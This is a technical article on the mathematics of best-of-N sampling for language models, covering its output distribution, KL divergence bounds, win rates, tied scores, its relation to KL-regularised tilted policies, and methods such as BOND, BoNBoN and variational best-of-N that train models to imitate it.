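# Best-of-N sampling as KL-constrained optimisation and as mode estimation: the theory and its limits

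## Best-of-N, the KL-constrained problem and the mode

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without further training. A developer independently draws N responses to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1 this is ordinary sampling. A larger N takes more computation and gives a higher score on average. Some papers call this procedure reranking or rejection sampling.

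For a fixed prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference policy, π_ref, generates the N candidates. Selecting among them changes how often each response is returned, so the output follows a different distribution, the best-of-N policy π_N. This policy exists only as the result of sampling and selection, with no network that stores it, so its properties take some work to derive.

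The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Its output is a proxy reward, while the true reward is the quality people want, such as a faithful summary or a correct proof. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of text-generation methods, describes how a reward function approximates what the user finds acceptable and a learned score then approximates that function. Selecting too strongly on the proxy can eventually lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising, a problem called overoptimisation. The definitions below use a single reward, r(y) for a response y, and hold whether r is the proxy or the true reward.

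### Distance from the reference policy

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and they object to it even where the reward is perfect, because a model that can produce only one text has lost its variety and any usable measure of its own uncertainty. Other reasons to stay near the reference policy are that heavy optimisation may damage its general abilities and that a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on.

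The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is the average log of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original policy, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-2 returns the worse output only when both draws produce it, so the worse output has probability 1/4 and the better one 3/4. The KL divergence of this policy from the original model is ¼ log(½) + ¾ log(3/2), or about 0.131 nats. Under best-of-N the better output has probability 1 − 2^(−N), and as N grows the divergence approaches its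 upper bound of log 2, about 0.693 nats.

KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces. It is also not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance. Swapping the two policies in the coin example gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.131.

### The KL-constrained problem and its solution

Now fix a budget of Δ nats. The KL-constrained problem asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among all those that stay within the budget:

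maximise E_π[r(y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ

People who train models more often charge for divergence than cap it. The penalised form of the problem is

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β > 0 is the price of a nat. A low price makes a large departure from π_ref worthwhile.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define the tilted policy as the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

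π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Put that into the penalised objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

Z does not depend on π, so the choice of π affects only the last term. That term reaches its minimum, zero, only when π = π_β, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum.

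π_β also solves the constrained problem. If its KL divergence from the reference is exactly Δ nats, any policy with a higher expected reward must exceed that budget, since otherwise it would beat π_β on the penalised objective. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the constrained version directly and shows that its solution is also unique. Each budget, up to a maximum, has its own β.

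Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, where π_ref is a prior belief about what to write, exp(r(y)/β) is evidence about what is good, and the tilted policy is the posterior. This interpretation distinguishes the error of choosing the wrong target distribution from the error of approximating the right one badly.

### Three outcomes

With only two outcomes, any policy that makes the better one more likely than the reference does, but not certain, is a tilted policy for some β, so it takes three outcomes to tell best-of-N and tilting apart. Suppose a model has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The best response is also the rarest. The table gives the tilted policy at several values of β.

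| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.112 | 0.611 | 0.277 | 1.164 | 0.182 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.435 | 0.536 | 1.506 | 0.691 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.900 | 1.899 | 1.794 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.303 |

The second row is calculated by multiplying 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 by 1, e and e², which gives 0.300, 1.631 and 0.739, and dividing each by their sum, 2.670. The bottom row shows the largest useful KL budget in this example. Putting all probability on C gives a KL divergence from the reference of log 10, or about 2.303 nats, and a larger budget cannot increase the expected reward. The KL divergence needed per unit of extra reward also rises. The first 0.36 of extra expected reward requires 0.18 nats, and the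 last 0.10 requires about half a nat.

### The mode

The mode of a distribution is its single most probable outcome. In the example, the reference policy's mode is B, with probability 0.6. The tilted policy's mode is B at β = 1 and C at β = 0.5. The term "the mode" is therefore ambiguous unless the distribution is specified.

The mode depends on whether an outcome is a whole response or only its final answer, so any claim about the mode must specify which is meant. Suppose a model is given an arithmetic problem, and each response contains working followed by a final answer. One response, ending in 17, has probability 0.30, and five differently worded responses, each with probability 0.14, end in 18. The most probable response then ends in 17, but the most probable final answer is 18, with a total probability of 0.70.

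Methods exist for estimating both kinds of mode. Welleck and colleagues call the search for the most probable full response maximum a posteriori decoding. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, approximates this search with little compute but can miss the true maximum. Other methods sample many solutions to a problem and take the most common final answer. Neither kind of mode is necessarily good. Korbak and colleagues remark that the single most likely output of a language model is often poor.

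### A shared limit

As N grows and the tilt gets stronger, best-of-N and tilting both concentrate on the highest-reward outcome. In the three-outcome example, best-of-N fails to return C only if all N draws miss it. The probability of C is therefore 1 − 0.9^N, which is 0.651 at N = 10 and 0.995 at N = 50, and tends to 1 as N grows.

Under the tilted policy, the ratio of C's probability to B's is (0.1/0.6) exp(1/β), which grows without bound as β goes to zero. The ratio of C's probability to A's grows even faster, so all the probability again ends up on C.

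The argument holds for any finite set of responses. Let p be the probability that a single draw from π_ref has the highest reward among the responses π_ref can produce. Best-of-N returns a top-reward response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Tilting multiplies the weight of any lower-reward response relative to a top one by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. If several responses tie for the top and best-of-N breaks ties at random, both methods divide the probability among them in proportion to π_ref. However, best-of-N is unlikely to find a top response until N is of the order of 1/p, and p can be astronomically small for a paragraph of text.

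A similar example exists for flow and diffusion models, which produce images and other data by gradually transforming noise. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) considers a distribution with two equal peaks, one on each side of zero, and a reward that subtracts R from anything on the left. The tilted distribution puts probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) on the right-hand side, where λ plays the part of 1/β. Best-of-n, applied to an approximate sampler that lands on the right half the time, gives 1 − 2^(−n). Both tend to one. (The paper calls the peaks "modes", a common usage and a different one from the definition above.)

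The fact that best-of-N and tilting share a limit does not show that they are equivalent. A procedure that returns a draw from π_ref with probability 1/N, and C otherwise, also converges to C as N grows. But at every finite N it keeps A and B in their original ratio of one to two. No tilted policy does that, because tilting always raises the probability of B relative to A.

Best-of-N uses the rewards only to rank the candidates, while the tilted policy depends on the size of the rewards. If the reward of C rises from 2 to 20, best-of-N behaves exactly as before, but the tilted policy at β = 1 goes from choosing C 28 per cent of the time to choosing it almost always. Whether the two methods agree at finite N must therefore depend on some property of the rewards that does not show up in the limit.

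### How the comparison arose

Best-of-N entered work on language models as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, mainly by reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty in the reward. They also drew N summaries from the model they had started with and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They used the results as extra material for human comparison and as a test of scoring methods, with N as high as 2,048. An appendix reports that, at the same average reward, human judges found the two methods similar in quality, but the reinforcement-learning policy was farther from the starting model in KL divergence. This observation later interested theorists. The paper calculated the divergence for best-of-N as log N − (N−1)/N,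 which was later shown to be an upper bound rather than the exact value.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-N the main method. The system, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, answered long questions by drawing 4, 16 or 64 attempts, depending on the size of the model. Judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its answers without selection 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Best-of-64 uses 64 times as much sampling on every question, which Nakano and colleagues named as one possible cause of the difference. They also suggested that the reward model might be harder for best-of-N to exploit, because much of the reward model's training data came from best-of-N.

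By then the standard way to make such comparisons was to plot reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, and found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to make comparable progress. They advised against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise, because a policy can drift in ways that increase KL but have nothing to do with reward. Most of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so the result is weaker evidence about the penalised problem than it looks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still measure optimisation effort by a KL budget for both best-of-N and tilting.

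Later experiments repeated the pattern, with best-of-N often matching or beating KL-regularised reinforcement learning on these plots. The tilted policy is by definition the best available at each KL budget, so no policy can lie above its curve. Reinforcement learning only approximates that optimum, so a cruder method can come closer to it. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for asking whether best-of-N is a good or even optimal solution to the KL-constrained problem.

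Two claims in the theory that followed need testing. The first is that best-of-N, at a suitable N, yields the same or nearly the same policy as solving the KL-constrained problem, so that choosing N amounts to choosing a KL budget. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for very long outputs, under strong simplifying assumptions. The second is that best-of-N estimates a mode, meaning that what it returns, or returns most often, is the most probable response or final answer under some distribution. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) builds a method on one form of this idea, in which the distribution is that of best-of-N's own output.

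## The distribution that best-of-N samples from, and its KL divergence

If no two responses have the same score, the distribution of best-of-N's output has an exact one-line formula. Let F(y), the reward rank of a response y, be the probability that a draw from π_ref scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The two differ only by the probability of drawing y itself, so F(y) − F⁻(y) = π_ref(y).

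Best-of-N returns something that scores no higher than y only if all N draws score no higher than y. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is F(y)^N. By the same reasoning, best-of-N returns something strictly worse than y with probability F⁻(y)^N. Subtracting gives the probability of y itself:

π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the three-outcome example, A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so their ranks are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. At N = 4 the formula gives A probability 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, B probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.648, and C the remaining 0.344. Best-of-4 more than triples the probability of C, slightly raises that of B and almost eliminates A.

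Beirami and colleagues prove the formula with a construction that is also useful for the KL divergence. They arrange the responses from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1 and give each one a segment as long as its reference probability. Picking a point uniformly at random and returning the response whose segment contains it gives a sample from π_ref. Picking N points this way and returning the response whose segment contains the rightmost one gives a sample from best-of-N.

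Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-N, rewrite the formula as a reweighting of the reference policy:

π_N(y) = π_ref(y) × F(y)^(N−1) × Σ_{i=1..N} [F⁻(y)/F(y)]^(i−1)

The factor F(y)^(N−1) penalises low-ranked responses. The sum lies between 1 and N and accounts for repeated draws, since a second copy of a common response among the candidates adds nothing to its chance of selection. For B at N = 4, the penalty is 0.729 and the sum is 1.481, which multiply to 1.08, the ratio of 0.648 to 0.6. Since the penalty never exceeds 1 and the sum never exceeds N, best-of-N can multiply the probability of a response by at most N.

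If every response is very improbable, F and F⁻ are almost equal and the sum is close to N. In the continuous limit, where no single response has positive probability, the ratio of the new density to the old is exactly

N F(y)^(N−1)

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, give the simplest case, in which y is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reward increases with y. The best-of-n density is then n y^(n−1). With four samples, a response of median rank is half as likely as it is with a single sample, and a response at the very top is four times as likely. Best-of-4 makes responses above a rank of about 0.63 more likely, which is the top 37 per cent. With 100 samples, only the top 4.5 per cent become more likely.

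The formula depends only on the order of the rewards, so rescaling them has no effect. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this invariance is one reason why imitating best-of-N may resist reward hacking better than standard reinforcement learning. The invariance protects against a reward model that exaggerates the differences between responses, but not against one that ranks them in the wrong order, because best-of-N will select a bad response that scores highest, whatever the margin.

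The formula also implies that applying best-of-N to the output of best-of-M gives best-of-MN, because the first round turns the rank F into F^M and the second turns that into F^(MN). Ten successive rounds of best-of-2 therefore amount to best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues use this fact to train a model towards a large N in small steps.

### The KL formula

In the continuous case the KL divergence of π_N from π_ref does not depend on the model or on the reward. The rank u of a draw from π_ref is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rank of a best-of-N response has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore

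KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N + (N − 1) E[log u]

where the expectation is over the rank of a best-of-N response. That rank is the largest of N uniform numbers, and its N-th power is itself uniform. The log of a uniform number averages −1, so log u averages −1/N, and

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N

A rougher argument gives almost the same answer. Suppose a developer discards every draw outside the top 1/N of the reference distribution. This multiplies the density of the remaining draws by N, so the KL divergence is log N. Best-of-N is less strict, because for large N there is a 37 per cent chance that its best draw falls below the top 1/N. Its KL divergence is therefore lower by (N − 1)/N, or nearly one nat.

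The KL divergence grows slowly with N. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gave the formula and noted that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. In the settings OpenAI had studied, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. The post also stated that the formula is exact when the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model with a limit on response length never meets this condition, because it can produce only finitely many texts.

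### Why it is only an upper bound

After Stiennon and colleagues, many papers used log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound when the set of responses is finite.

Each response now has a segment of positive length on the line from 0 to 1. Best-of-N favours the right-hand end of every segment over the left-hand end. The integral above counts this shift within segments, even though it has no effect on the output because both ends stand for the same text.

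Suppose the segment for a response y runs from a to b. The response contributes (b^N − a^N) log[(b^N − a^N)/(b − a)] to the true KL divergence. The integral over the same segment exceeds this contribution by π_N(y) times the KL divergence between the density N u^(N−1), normalised on that segment, and the uniform density on it. This excess is positive for N of 2 or more. Summing over the segments gives the bound, and the total excess is the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence.

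Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound differently. The proof compares the distribution of an exponentially distributed random number with that of the largest of N such numbers. The KL divergence between these distributions is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. A suitable function turns the single number into a reward from π_ref and the largest number into a reward from best-of-N. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to draws from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Equality holds if the function loses no information, which requires that the rewards have a continuous and strictly increasing cumulative distribution and that each reward identifies its response.

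The table compares the formula with exact values for the fair coin, where one of two equally likely outputs is better, and for the three-outcome example.

| N | log N − (N−1)/N | Fair coin, exact | Three outcomes, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.693 | 2.302 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

The exact values level off at log 2 for the coin and log 10 for the three outcomes, while the formula keeps rising. At N = 1,000, the formula's value for the coin is more than eight times the exact value.

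The formula can only overstate the KL divergence. A graph of reward against KL divergence that relies on it therefore places best-of-N too far to the right and makes it look less efficient than it is, so Beirami and colleagues describe the published curves as conservative. The error matters more when the divergence is an input to another calculation. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) forecast how much human-rated quality will improve under light optimisation, and the main term of their forecast is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. They measure this divergence for best-of-N on a pilot set of scored items. Using the formula instead would inflate the main term by about 22 per cent for a fair coin at N = 2.

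### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap from above by

gap ≤ 2N(N − 1) Σ_y π_ref(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from π_ref are the same response. N draws form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million and N = 100, that is 0.02 nats, which is negligible compared with the formula's 3.6. The paper therefore treats the formula as accurate when N²δ is much smaller than 1, which makes repeated samples rare.

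This condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary. For a large number L of equally likely responses, a series expansion of the excess on each segment gives a gap of roughly (N/L)²/24 while N is well below L. With a million responses and N = 1,000, that is about 0.00000004 nats, whereas the upper bound is 2 nats. The gap is still only about 0.04 nats at N = L, but it reaches 1.3 nats at N = 10L. Beirami and colleagues' plots for uniform distributions with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes show the formula following the true divergence closely until N approaches the number of outcomes, after which the true divergence levels off.

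A lower bound on the gap comes from the top response alone. Let ε be its reference probability and let q = (1 − ε)^N be the chance that all N draws miss it. Then

gap ≥ (1 − q) [log(Nε/(1 − q)) − (N − 1)/N] − (N − 1) q log(1 − ε)

For large N, the right-hand side grows like log(Nε). When N is much larger than 1/ε, best-of-N returns the top response almost every time and its KL divergence stays near log(1/ε), while the formula keeps growing with log N.

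Neither bound is much use for the three-outcome example at N = 4. The true gap is 0.191 nats, while the upper bound is 11 nats and the lower bound is 0.001 nats. The lower bound is so small because a top response with a probability of 0.1 has little effect when N is only 4. In a segment-by-segment calculation, 0.184 nats of the gap come from B, the second-best response, which covers 60 per cent of the line.

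The divergence can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with 200 outcomes, where the best has a probability of 0.00001, the second-best 0.001 and the third-best 0.1. After a few dozen samples, best-of-N returns the third-best outcome almost every time, and the divergence levels off near log 10, or 2.3 nats. It rises again when N reaches around 1,000 and the second-best outcome starts to appear among the samples, and once more at around 100,000, when the best does. A smooth function of N such as log N − (N − 1)/N cannot reproduce these steps.

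For real language models, the gap depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues sampled from Google's Gemma 2 9B on four hand-picked prompts, first with the model's own log-likelihood as the reward and then with a preference for short answers. On prompts that allow little variety, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. The formula should be close when the prompt calls for a paragraph of free text, because no single response dominates, provided that the scores are distinct.

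### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can list all the responses of a language model, so the exact KL divergence is usually out of reach. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the reference probability of the response that best-of-N returned, which a developer can read off the model. It relies on the function

d_N(ε) = (1 − ε)^N [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] log{[1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε}

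The first term is calculated as if the distribution over lower-scoring responses were continuous, and the second is the exact contribution of a top response with probability ε. If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring response, d_N(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence, and it is never larger than log N − (N − 1)/N.

In practice no one knows the probability of the highest-scoring of all possible responses, because the sample may not contain it. The estimator therefore uses the probability of the highest-scoring response in the sample. This makes the estimate random, so the proof of the upper bound no longer applies. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is still an upper bound on average, and report that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests agree.

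The three-outcome example at N = 4 agrees with it too. The estimate is 0.602 when A wins, 0.418 when B wins and 0.635 when C wins. The average, weighted by each outcome's probability of winning, is 0.494 nats, while the true value is 0.445 and the formula gives 0.636. A single estimate can fall below the true value, as it does when B wins, so the developer has to average over several runs. The estimate varies most when the candidates only occasionally include a rare, high-scoring response.

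The average of a simpler estimate, log{[1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε}, is provably an upper bound, because best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws, so π_N(y) is at most 1 − (1 − π_ref(y))^N. However, this estimate is too high by almost a full nat when responses are rare. In the three-outcome example it averages 0.747, worse than the formula it was meant to improve on.

### The win rate

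The win rate of best-of-N is the probability that the selected response outscores a fresh draw from π_ref, with ties counted as half. Like the KL divergence, it has a simple upper bound, which Beirami and colleagues prove to be N/(N + 1).

To see why, draw N + 1 responses, giving N to best-of-N and the last to its opponent. If all the scores differ, each response is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1). Now suppose the opponent's response ties for the highest score with k of the other N. If the winner were chosen at random from these k + 1 responses, best-of-N would win the tie with probability k/(k + 1), and its overall chance of winning would still be N/(N + 1). The win rate instead counts a tie as half a win, which is at most k/(k + 1), so ties can lower the win rate below N/(N + 1) but can't raise it above.

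The exact value follows from the ranks. A response y beats or ties with a fresh draw at an average credit of [F(y) + F⁻(y)]/2, which Beirami and colleagues call its calibrated reward. For A, B and C this gives 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. At N = 4 the win rate is therefore

0.008 × 0.15 + 0.648 × 0.6 + 0.344 × 0.95 ≈ 0.717

against a bound of 0.8. (For this example the paper prints calibrated rewards of 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which do not match its own definition. They would give a win rate of 0.815, above the bound that the same paper proves.)

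The win rate falls short of N/(N + 1) by at most (N − 1)/2 times the probability that two draws coincide. If no response has probability above one in a million, the shortfall is less than 0.00005 at N = 100. If the top response is common, the shortfall persists as N grows. Best-of-N then returns the top response almost every time, but the single draw it is compared with is the same response with probability ε, so the win rate tends to 1 − ε/2, which is 0.75 for the fair coin.

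### Tied scores

Many scoring methods produce ties. A unit test for code or a checker for mathematical answers may only report pass or fail. The formula F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N then gives the probability that best-of-N returns any response with the same score as y, and a further rule has to divide that probability among them. If best-of-N chooses at random among the tied candidates, the division follows the reference policy:

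π_N(y) = [π_ref(y)/m(y)] × [F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N], where m(y) = F(y) − F⁻(y)

Here m(y) is the total reference probability of all responses with y's score. Returning the earliest of the tied candidates gives the same distribution.

Suppose a model passes a checker with probability 0.2. Best-of-16 returns a passing response with probability 1 − 0.8^16, or 0.972. Selection changes only the probability of passing, so the KL divergence from the model equals that of a coin with bias 0.972 from one with bias 0.2, which is 1.44 nats. The divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, for any N. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16, which is above this limit. The win rate, as judged by the checker, is 0.886, below the bound of 16/17, or 0.941.

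This failure comes from repeated scores, not repeated text. The formula is accurate only when repeated scores are rare. Under a pass/fail checker they are unavoidable, so the formula is wrong even if every response is so improbable that no one ever sees it twice. Beirami and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that no two responses have the same score.

Mroueh extends the upper bound to tied scores, provided that selection does not change the distribution of responses given their score. Choosing at random among tied candidates ensures this.

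Sessa and colleagues instead suggest breaking ties by any fixed ordering of the responses. This restores the original law but changes the policy. If the ordering were alphabetical and every response very rare, best-of-16 in the example above would have a KL divergence of 1.84 nats instead of 1.44. It would pass the checker no more often, and the extra 0.4 nats would come entirely from favouring responses at one end of the alphabet.

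### A cap on rare events

One guarantee needs no assumption about the reward at all. Take any set of responses, such as those that contain a working exploit, and let p be its probability under π_ref. Best-of-N can return a member of the set only if at least one of the N draws belongs to it. The probability after selection is therefore at most

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The bound holds even if the reward has ties, is badly trained, or is designed to find the worst possible response. In the last case, the reward ranks every harmful response above all others, and the probability that best-of-N returns a harmful one reaches exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N.

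If harmful responses have a total probability p of 0.00001 before selection and N is 1,000, their probability after selection is at most 0.00995. So even a reward model that always scores them highest cannot make them appear in more than one per cent of outputs.

A limit on KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection. At N = 1,000 the KL formula gives 5.9 nats. A different policy at the same divergence could give the event a probability of 0.57, because KL divergence averages the log ratio, and multiplying the probability of one rare event by 57,000 adds only about 6 nats. Tilting towards the reward can produce such a policy if the reward on the rare event is extreme enough, but best-of-N cannot produce one because it never multiplies a probability by more than N. Mroueh also bounds the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1 and so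 gives more weight to large ratios. For best-of-N it is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which grows roughly like N/2, while the KL bound grows like log N.

The cap is of no use for harms that are already common. If p is 0.01 and N is 1,000, then Np is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The exact expression gives 0.99996. A fault found in one answer in a hundred, such as flattery or padding, can therefore appear in practically every selected answer if the reward model scores it highly. Here p is the total probability of all answers with the fault. A million different flattering answers may each be extremely rare, but if together they make up one per cent of the model's output, p is 0.01.

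The safety the cap provides also depends on the prompt, because p does. A prompt written to provoke a harmful response can raise p by several orders of magnitude before any selection. Even a one per cent chance of serious harm may be far too high in a system that answers millions of questions a day.

Selecting more than once within a response weakens the cap on how much selection can raise a probability. In blockwise best-of-N, the model draws N continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from it. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then at most the expected number of blocks times (log N − (N − 1)/N). With ten blocks and N = 4, the bound is 6.4 nats, which whole-response selection reaches only at about 1,570 samples. Each block can multiply a probability by up to 4, so ten blocks can multiply it by up to 4^10, or about a million. That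 cap does not constrain an event that starts at one in 100,000.

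## Which KL-constrained problem best-of-N solves

Papers often describe best-of-N as a solution to the KL-constrained problem, but they mean different things by this. For a continuous reward, best-of-N is always the exact optimum if the log of each response's rank replaces its reward. Its win rate is also within one percentage point of the highest that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence. But it matches the tilted policy for the original reward only when the rewards follow one particular distribution.

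### The log-rank reward

In the continuous case, best-of-N multiplies the reference density of a response by N F(y)^(N−1), where F is the reward rank. This can be written as an exponential:

π_N(y) = π_ref(y) exp((N − 1) log F(y)) / (1/N)

This is the formula for a tilted policy with reward (N − 1) log F(y) and β = 1. The normalising constant also agrees. Z is the average of F^(N−1) over draws from π_ref, whose ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, and the integral of u^(N−1) over that range is 1/N. Since the tilted policy is the unique optimum of the penalised problem, best-of-N is the one policy that maximises

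(N − 1) E_π[log F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Dividing the objective by N − 1 gives the version that Sessa and colleagues use, with reward log F and β = 1/(N − 1). β is 1 for best-of-2, 1/3 for best-of-4 and 0.01 for best-of-101.

The same reward, log F, works for every N, and raising N changes only the weight on the KL penalty. Finding such a reward for a single N would mean little, because any policy π that gives positive probability to everything π_ref can produce is the tilted policy for the reward log(π/π_ref), and so is optimal for that reward.

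The log penalises low ranks heavily. A response at the first percentile has a reward of −4.61, one at the median −0.69 and one at the top 0. Moving from the first percentile to the median therefore gains 3.91, while moving from the median to the top gains only 0.69. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-N mainly steers a model away from bad responses, and give this as a second reason why it may resist reward hacking. This description fits small N better than large N, because the objective multiplies log F by N − 1. At N = 1,000, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at the 99.9th percentile by more than 8,000 times as much as that of one at the 99th.

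With a finite set of responses, the exact reward needs a correction for repeated draws. Sessa and colleagues add 1/(N − 1) times the log of the sum in their formula for π_N, which is at most log N/(N − 1). The correction depends on N, so a single reward no longer works for every N. In the three-outcome example, the corrected rewards of A, B and C are −1.204, 0.026 and 0.412 at N = 4, and −1.204, −0.060 and 0.208 at N = 10. The increase in reward from B to C is 31 per cent of the increase from A to B at N = 4, and 23 per cent at N = 10. Shifting or rescaling a reward does not change this ratio, so no choice of β can make one reward produce both policies.

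### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Several groups have tried to avoid drawing N samples for every answer by training a model whose single samples follow π_N. The log-rank form provides a training objective for this.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise KL(π ‖ π_N), where π is the model in training. In the continuous case this equals

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (N − 1) E_π[log F(y)] − log N

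The last term is constant, so the task is ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning with log F as the reward. For finite sets of responses, Amini and colleagues prove that a similar expression bounds their objective, and they report that training on the bound works about as well.

The rank F(y) cannot be computed directly, because it depends on every response the reference model could give. The trainer estimates it by drawing a batch of reference responses to the same prompt and counting how many score lower than y. The log of this estimate is too low on average, because the log is concave, but the error shrinks as the batch grows.

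Amini and colleagues tested the method on a small GPT-2 model that continues film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They compared it with standard KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the BoNBoN method described below, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Best-of-N itself gave the best trade-off between performance and KL divergence. Among the trained models, variational best-of-N produced half of the points on the frontier of that trade-off.

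BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of two KL divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. Minimising the forward divergence, KL(π_N ‖ π), amounts to ordinary supervised training on the responses that best-of-N selects. It penalises a model for missing responses that best-of-N would return, and can leave the model spread too widely. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_N), penalises responses that best-of-N would rarely return, and can make the model collapse onto a few. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8 and 16 reference samples to estimate each rank, training with equal weights reduced both divergences, whereas training on either one alone did not reduce both.

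Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also use the losing responses. Take the best and worst of N draws, and compare how much best-of-N raises or lowers the density of each. The difference between the two log ratios is

(N − 1) [log F(best) − log F(worst)]

The rank of the best draw has an average log of −1/N, and that of the worst has an average log of −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). The difference between their log probability ratios therefore averages (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), whatever the model or reward. For N = 8 this is 18.15. BoNBoN uses a squared penalty to push the difference towards this number for every pair, and adds a supervised loss on the best draws. Without the supervised loss, a model can keep the penalty low while making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the worst falls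 by a larger factor. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

Gui and colleagues state that both losses have best-of-N as their target. This is not quite right for the penalty on pairs, because best-of-N matches the number only on average, as do many other policies. For N = 2, the policy that minimises the squared penalty has a density relative to π_ref proportional to exp(2F), while best-of-2 has one proportional to F. BoNBoN therefore aims at a compromise between these two policies.

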